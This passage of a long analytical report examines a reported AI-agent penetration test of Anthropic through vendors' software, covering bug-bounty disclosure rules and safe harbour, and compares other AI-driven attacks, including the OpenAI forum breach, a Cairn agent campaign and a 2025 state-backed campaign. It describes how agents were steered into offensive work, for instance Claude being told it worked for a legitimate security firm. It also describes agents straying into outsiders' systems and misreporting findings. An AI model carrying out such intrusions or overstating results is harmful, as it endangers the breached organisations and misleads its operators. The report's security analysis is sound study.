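Under the May rules, a researcher may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party or the public before Anthropic confirms in writing. Cathedral kept the vendors' names secret, but that alone does not satisfy this rule.

Cathedral also told the vendors, which was probably allowed. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organisations' services, and only the vendors could have repaired the products.

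It is harder to judge whether the rules were broken when the government got Cathedral's report, because it isn't public who provided it. Cathedral is the likelier source, since it works for several federal agencies and Anthropic had little reason to circulate a document it considered exaggerated. But the report could have come from Anthropic, whose rules allow it to share the contents of reports with third parties to get flaws fixed.

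It isn't public who gave the Post the draft either. The rule binds Cathedral, not officials or journalists, so if an official leaked the draft, Cathedral's breach would be giving it to the government without confirmation. Anthropic may have agreed to all of this in writing. Europa Press quotes the company as objecting to the "supposed" national security implications of the findings, but not to Cathedral disclosing them. That is weak evidence that Anthropic had agreed, since it may just have thought that complaining about publicity would look bad.

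HackerOne's own rules would not have allowed Cathedral to publish by 26 October. The May text tells researchers to follow those rules, which vary with the setting a company chooses. Under the default setting, if a researcher asks to publish a report on a repaired flaw and the company neither agrees nor refuses, the report becomes public after 30 days. Cathedral reported its findings in October, so the earliest possible date was 31 October. A company can instead choose a setting that requires its agreement. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* then allow researchers to publish as a last resort if a formal request goes unanswered for 180 days, which here means 30 March 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic's rules do not make clear which setting it uses.

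Some researchers think such rules give companies too much control. In *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), binreaper rates HackerOne's policy the best for researchers among four platforms, but complains that its opt-outs let a company stay silent indefinitely. binreaper quotes guidelines from 2019 that let a researcher publish after 180 days if the company was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline. The newer standards allow publication as a last resort only when a company doesn't respond, so a company that responds with a refusal can apparently keep the report secret permanently.

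Anthropic gives itself more freedom when it finds a flaw itself. Under the deadlines that apply from 2027, it aims to share details publicly as soon as a repair is out, even if the 30 or 45 days haven't passed. It then generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. The Post's story gave no such details and, by Anthropic's account, came after the repairs. The article would not have been premature under that standard, but the standard wasn't yet in force and covers only flaws Anthropic discovers.

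The written confirmation is meant to prevent harm to Anthropic, its customers and others while a flaw remains unfixed. The Post's article probably did no such harm. The circulation in government is harder to assess, because nobody has said whether it began before or after the repairs.

Anthropic faced an argument about secrecy earlier in 2026 over Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Tech Brew reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company that no one should face contractual limits on warning others about urgent cyber risks. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic then let participants share their findings with government agencies, journalists and the public, among others. Glasswing's rules are separate from the bounty's, so this change gave Cathedral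 no permission to share its findings. But the change makes it awkward for Anthropic to insist that bounty researchers stay silent, at least once a flaw is repaired.

### Were the vendors' systems covered?

Anthropic's older disclosure policy clearly excluded any system that a third party, including a service provider, owned, operated or controlled, even if the system had an Anthropic web address. Researchers had to follow the third party's rules to test such a system.

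The bounty text of 7 May has no such sentence. It offers $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for flaws that third parties fix in coordination with Anthropic. The company evidently expected some reports about other people's software, but that isn't the same as inviting researchers to attack that software. For instance, a researcher might find a flaw in Anthropic's own website and trace it to a component that another company wrote, without touching that company's computers.

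Anthropic may have dropped the exclusion deliberately, lost it when it merged the two programmes, or moved it elsewhere, possibly to the Responsible Disclosure Policy or the programme's list of covered assets (the websites, apps and code that researchers may test). Such a list must exist, because the May rules refer to "core" assets and "in-scope" code repositories, but the rules don't reproduce it and none of the coverage cites it.

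Under GitHub's bounty, researchers who test a GitHub web address that isn't listed get neither a reward nor the promised legal protection. Anthropic's May text doesn't specify what happens to researchers who test an unlisted system.

Even a list that named the vendors' products would not have been enough by itself, because Anthropic can give permission only for its own data. Suppose a flaw in a recruiting tool lets a tester read the records of all 500 companies that use it. Anthropic can let the tester read Anthropic's records, but it can't give permission on behalf of the other 499 companies, or of the vendor, whose service might crash during the test. GitHub tells researchers that it can't authorise research on behalf of others, and that a third party may still sue them or call the police.

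Anthropic may still have been able to authorize parts of the test, because it controls its own account with a vendor, the account's settings and the permissions of its integrations. If the agents got in through a wrong setting, Anthropic's consent might have covered nearly everything they did. But both companies describe flaws in the vendors' software, and the agents presumably had to probe the software itself to find them.

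Anthropic accepts this limit in its own work. Its disclosure principles cover closed-source software, whose code the maker keeps private, only where Anthropic has permission to research it. Cathedral may also have had permission, either directly from the vendors or through the vendors' own bug bounties. It says that it notified the vendors, but doesn't say that it asked for their permission first.

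No account reports Anthropic objecting that the vendors' systems were off limits, and Yildirim describes the hack as part of the bounty programme. Anthropic probably regarded at least some of the testing as covered, since saying the whole route was out of bounds would have been a stronger accusation than incomplete disclosure. The vendors haven't complained publicly either, though doing so would reveal who they are.

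### What safe harbour protects

Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Without it, looking for flaws in somebody else's computers can be a crime in the United States, even if the researcher means well.

In the May text, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research if the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, so breaking one rule would not automatically end the protection. But Anthropic decides in its "sole determination" whether the effort was good enough, and in this dispute it would be judging a company it has publicly accused. No account reports that Anthropic has threatened legal action.

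HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that companies can adopt, goes further. It defines good-faith research, treats it as authorised, and commits the company not to report the researcher either. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. HackerOne lists Anthropic's older programme as covered by this statement, but the field is blank in its record for the bounty. Researchers may have lost some protection in the move, or the record may just be incomplete.

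Neither promise binds a vendor. HackerOne says this explicitly and adds that a company can't authorise research on third-party infrastructure. Cathedral's greatest legal risk may therefore come from the vendors, even if Anthropic is satisfied.

GitHub partly closes this gap by getting an affected third party's written commitment not to sue before it passes on a researcher's findings. Anthropic's rules let it share findings without such a commitment, but it must keep the researcher's name and contact details private unless the researcher agrees to share them or the law requires it. A lone researcher who finds a flaw in a vendor's product would be much safer under GitHub's arrangement. Cathedral gave up most of the benefit of anonymity when it notified the vendors itself.

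### Strict limits or realistic tests?

The first argument for strict limits is that they protect people who never agreed to the test. Applicants gave Anthropic their details to get a job, and staff wrote their Slack messages for colleagues. A researcher who reads this information invades their privacy even if the motive is good.

AI agents make limits more important, because they can take many steps before a person looks at what they are doing. Anthropic learned this from the three incidents in which its own models got into outsiders' systems. It began reviewing the records on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It tried to contact the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's own staff missed the incidents for a while, so they have good reason to worry about strangers' agents in software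 that Anthropic doesn't control.

The case for realistic tests is that attackers target the weakest defences. If Cathedral had stopped after failing against Anthropic's own software, it would have had nothing to report from that effort, and the vendors' flaws might still be unfixed. A bounty that excludes vendors concentrates researchers on the software a company already defends best, and a $100 reward for flaws that third parties fix does little to change that.

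The need for realism is a strong argument for testing on live systems, but it doesn't justify reading real messages or keeping data. A company can plant a false salary record in its HR system and ask testers to find it. A tester who reports the planted figure proves that the route works without opening anyone's real pay record. Agents may still come across real records, so the tester would also need to log everything the agents open and hand over the full log.

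Permission from vendors is harder to get. A customer could ask for permission when signing the contract, or ask the vendor to set up a separate copy of the product with only invented data. The copy would protect other customers, but it might not have the same settings and integrations as the real account, which is often where the weaknesses are. The most useful test would use the real account with the vendor's written consent, a planted record as the target, and someone at the vendor ready to stop the agents.

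## What does the test show about AI agents as attackers?

An unnamed administration official quoted by Tangermann drew the most alarming conclusion from the test, that if youngsters with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Yildirim reports this as a fear that Chinese hackers could abuse similar flaws in business software.

Flaws in everyday software would be worrying even without AI agents. If they led to Anthropic's HR records, a foreign intelligence service could have used human hackers to exploit them. In 2020 Russian intelligence got into American government departments through SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, without using AI agents.

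The argument about youngsters is that China can do what Cathedral did, or soon will be able to, because Cathedral is small and new and China is neither. This holds only if Cathedral was a weak attacker, with no advantages that a foreign intelligence service lacks.

The conclusion is probably true even if the argument for it is poor. In November 2025, almost a year before the Post's story, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-backed group of using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. We would learn something new from the test if it showed how much less time, money and skill an attacker needs with AI agents, but most of the facts needed to judge that are not public.

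### How weak an attacker was Cathedral?

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| How expert was the team? | The founders' names and some of their careers, but not who ran the test |
| How well funded was it? | The company's funding, but not the cost of the test |
| How many attempts failed? | Several days of attempts on Anthropic's own software; nothing about other companies |
| What would skilled humans have needed? | Nothing |
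| Would older tools have found the flaws? | Nothing |

The company has $160 million in funding and a former Pentagon chief data officer among its founders, so the official's phrase "a bunch of kids" describes it poorly. Another founder, Luke Farritor, shared the main prize in the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read burnt Roman scrolls with machine learning. Neither the Pentagon job nor the prize is evidence of experience in breaking into computers, but the company has enough money to hire people with that experience.

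Cathedral also had less to lose than spies would from setting off an alarm, because Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. A foreign intelligence service usually wants to stay inside for months, and an alarm can ruin the operation. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity, so the test isn't evidence that AI agents can stay hidden, though Cathedral may not have tried to hide them.

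Cathedral may have tried other companies too, since its reported aim was to highlight the security problems of American AI developers. An attacker with a one-in-12 chance of getting into any given company has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one of 12, if the attempts are independent. A report on only that success would make the attacker look much more dangerous than the full record would. There is no evidence that Cathedral left out failed attempts on other companies, but it hasn't said that Anthropic was its only target.

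The test's most important gap is the lack of a human comparison. If experienced testers with ordinary tools would have found the same route in a day, the agents mainly saved labour. If they would have needed three working weeks (120 hours), the agents were about ten times as fast by the clock. Cathedral could find out by giving a human team a copy of the unrepaired products, if the vendors agreed.

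Outsiders also can't tell whether older tools would have worked without knowing the type of flaw. Ordinary security scanners are good at finding known flaws and common configuration mistakes. They are much worse at detecting that a product lets one customer read another's records, because that depends on what the product is supposed to allow.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated what its findings mean for national security. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) and 凤凰网 both report this objection, but neither gives a detailed argument for it. Anthropic's other statements suggest the argument that a foreign service taking the same route would have obtained office records, not models.

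The best counter-argument is that office messages can contain research secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly (Fortune, 2024). The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives didn't consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

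That reasoning is only partly convincing. The hacker's identity affected what happened to those particular secrets, but a foreign service could have read the same messages. Likewise, Cathedral is an American company that reported what it found, but the official was worried about who might come next. Whether Cathedral exaggerated depends largely on what the Slack messages said, which isn't public.

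### The OpenAI hack

OpenAI's case is much better documented. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, got in on 25 July 2026, and the public learned of it in September. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) gives dates, times and the steps of the attack.

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, forum software made by another company, and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that controlling the forum would let them into other OpenAI services. On 23 July they began to study how the forum handled uploaded images, and noticed it passed one common type of photo to a decoder called libheif. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed copy. The model found that the copy lacked some security fixes, so a specially made image could corrupt the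 computer's memory.

Turning this flaw into a working attack was harder. *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026) reports that the researchers struggled with Opus 4.8 until Anthropic released Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) adds that they combined the forum flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several services. They could then take over employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through a GitHub integration, reach OpenAI's internal code. They proved they had this access without reading anything secret by proposing a harmless change to the code.

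The researchers say the whole attack took under 72 hours. They controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July and had stopped all testing by about 15:30. However, they had already spent months researching leading AI companies and had looked at Discourse before. Like Cathedral's 12-hour figure, the 72-hour figure includes only the part that worked, not the preparation.

*Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) argues that the headlines gave the AI too much credit, because humans chose the target and found the weak point in the image uploads, and the sign-in weakness was OpenAI's mistake. Trent is right that humans steered the attack, but calling the forum flaw a patch-level problem makes it sound easier to spot than it was. The decoder's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier without labelling the change as a security fix, so a scanner that compares installed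 software with published security notices would probably have missed the flaw.

This case supports the official's worry better than Cathedral's does. A small team used a commercial model, and moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 made a visible difference. The case also resembles the Anthropic test, since the researchers got in through another company's software and used an integration to get further. But the researchers were experienced and knew where to look, and one success at one company doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

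### The campaign against 1,200 websites

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes an attacker who did far less of the work. From 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies. That is a success rate of roughly 8%, although some attempts may still have been running.

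The campaign came to light because the hacker left the control panels open to anyone on the internet. The panels belonged to Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who publishes as Snorre, found them by scanning the web. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) explains that a Cairn user sets a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they find on a shared board, decide what to do next and repeat this until they reach the goal or fail.

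Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, gives the details that are missing for Cathedral. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents apparently used both the Chinese model DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Snorre estimated that the models cost about $5,000, which is about $4 per site tried and at most $50 per company breached. At an assumed $100 an hour, $50 would buy half an hour of a human tester's time.

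In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel on the open internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported tricking the server into running their commands. The agents apparently decided by themselves to switch to a weaker target. Nobody outside Cathedral can say whether its agents also made such decisions by themselves.

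Cairn lets a person add hints while the agents work, so some of the break-ins may have involved more human help than the short instructions suggest. But Snorre counted over 1,100 attack projects across 14 panels, and nobody could have guided many of them closely.

The damage is less clear. Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's Cairn records but could not establish how much data the agents took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had read sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack affected only a separate product support site. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a website that one of its vendors runs. Many of the other companies didn't respond, so the evidence for those break-ins is mostly what the agents recorded. Breaking into a support site is also less impressive than reaching a company's HR records.

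### The state-backed campaign of 2025

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 comes closest to what the official feared. Anthropic detected it that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The attackers chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code that broke each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tried passwords and sorted through stolen data, mostly with standard security tools. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

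Anthropic said the group succeeded in a small number of cases. If that means three to five, the success rate was 10–17%, close to the website campaign's, although the targets were very different. Claude also gave its operators passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to check its claims. Anthropic was in a good position to detect the campaign because it sees what people do with its models, but it also sells those models for defence and may benefit from a dramatic account. Even so, the disclosure was awkward for Anthropic, because its own product had done most of the attackers' work.

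| Case | Way in | Targets | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | Vendors' business software | Anthropic; no others known | 1 |
| OpenAI hack | Forum software and a sign-in weakness | OpenAI | 1 |
| Website campaign | Flaws in online shops and related systems | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies, roughly 8% |
| 2025 campaign | Various weaknesses, found mostly with standard tools | About 30 organisations | "A small number" |

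### Measurements under controlled conditions

A laboratory test can include a comparison with humans that real attacks lack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute had built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

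Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real company's in some ways. No staff defended it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network, whereas Cathedral's agents had to find a way in. The result is therefore better evidence of what an agent could do after a break-in than of how easily it could break in.

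A paper the institute had published in March used the same network to measure progress. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can get that improvement by paying for more tokens, without knowing more about hacking.

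### Speed, scale and skill

There is good evidence that agents can complete an attack within a day or so, but most of it comes from outside the Cathedral test. The website campaign's 23 hours is a typical time across many successful attacks, while Cathedral's 12 hours comes from only one. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports a shorter time, but for a different task, collecting logins. None of these figures shows how much faster the agents were than people would have been. Defenders can also be quick. OpenAI confirmed its fix roughly 14 hours after the researchers' report, and Discourse had a fix ready within two days.

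Cathedral's test shows almost nothing about scale, because it has one known target. The website campaign is strong evidence that one attacker can now try more than a thousand targets for the price of a used car. Other attackers are doing similar things. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups misusing Cairn. Claims Journal mentions a separate series of AI-driven attacks, reported by the security firm Gambit in September, in which criminals breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. A low success rate gives companies little lasting protection at this scale, because an attacker who fails 92% of the time still gets into 80 companies out of 1,000.

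A state that wants one particular company's secrets gains less from being able to attack many targets, because it can't move on to an easier victim. It can still try many of that company's vendors, as Cathedral may have done. Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the open panels, but this is weak evidence, since a competent intelligence service would presumably have protected its panels with a password.

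The evidence on the agents' skill is mixed. Agents can find flaws that people have overlooked and turn them into working attacks, as the OpenAI case shows in detail. Cathedral's result is consistent with this, but outsiders cannot tell how much skill the agents needed without knowing the type of flaw or how much people helped. People did most of the work of choosing promising targets in the OpenAI hack and the 2025 campaign, although the agents in the website campaign sometimes found a weaker system on their own.

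The evidence is weakest that agents can stay hidden in a well-defended company, the skill a spy would need most. Anthropic caught the 2025 group partly because the attackers used Anthropic's model. A state could avoid being caught this way by running a model on its own computers, but it would still have to get past the victim's monitoring. Neither Cathedral's test nor the institute's simulation shows that agents can do this reliably.
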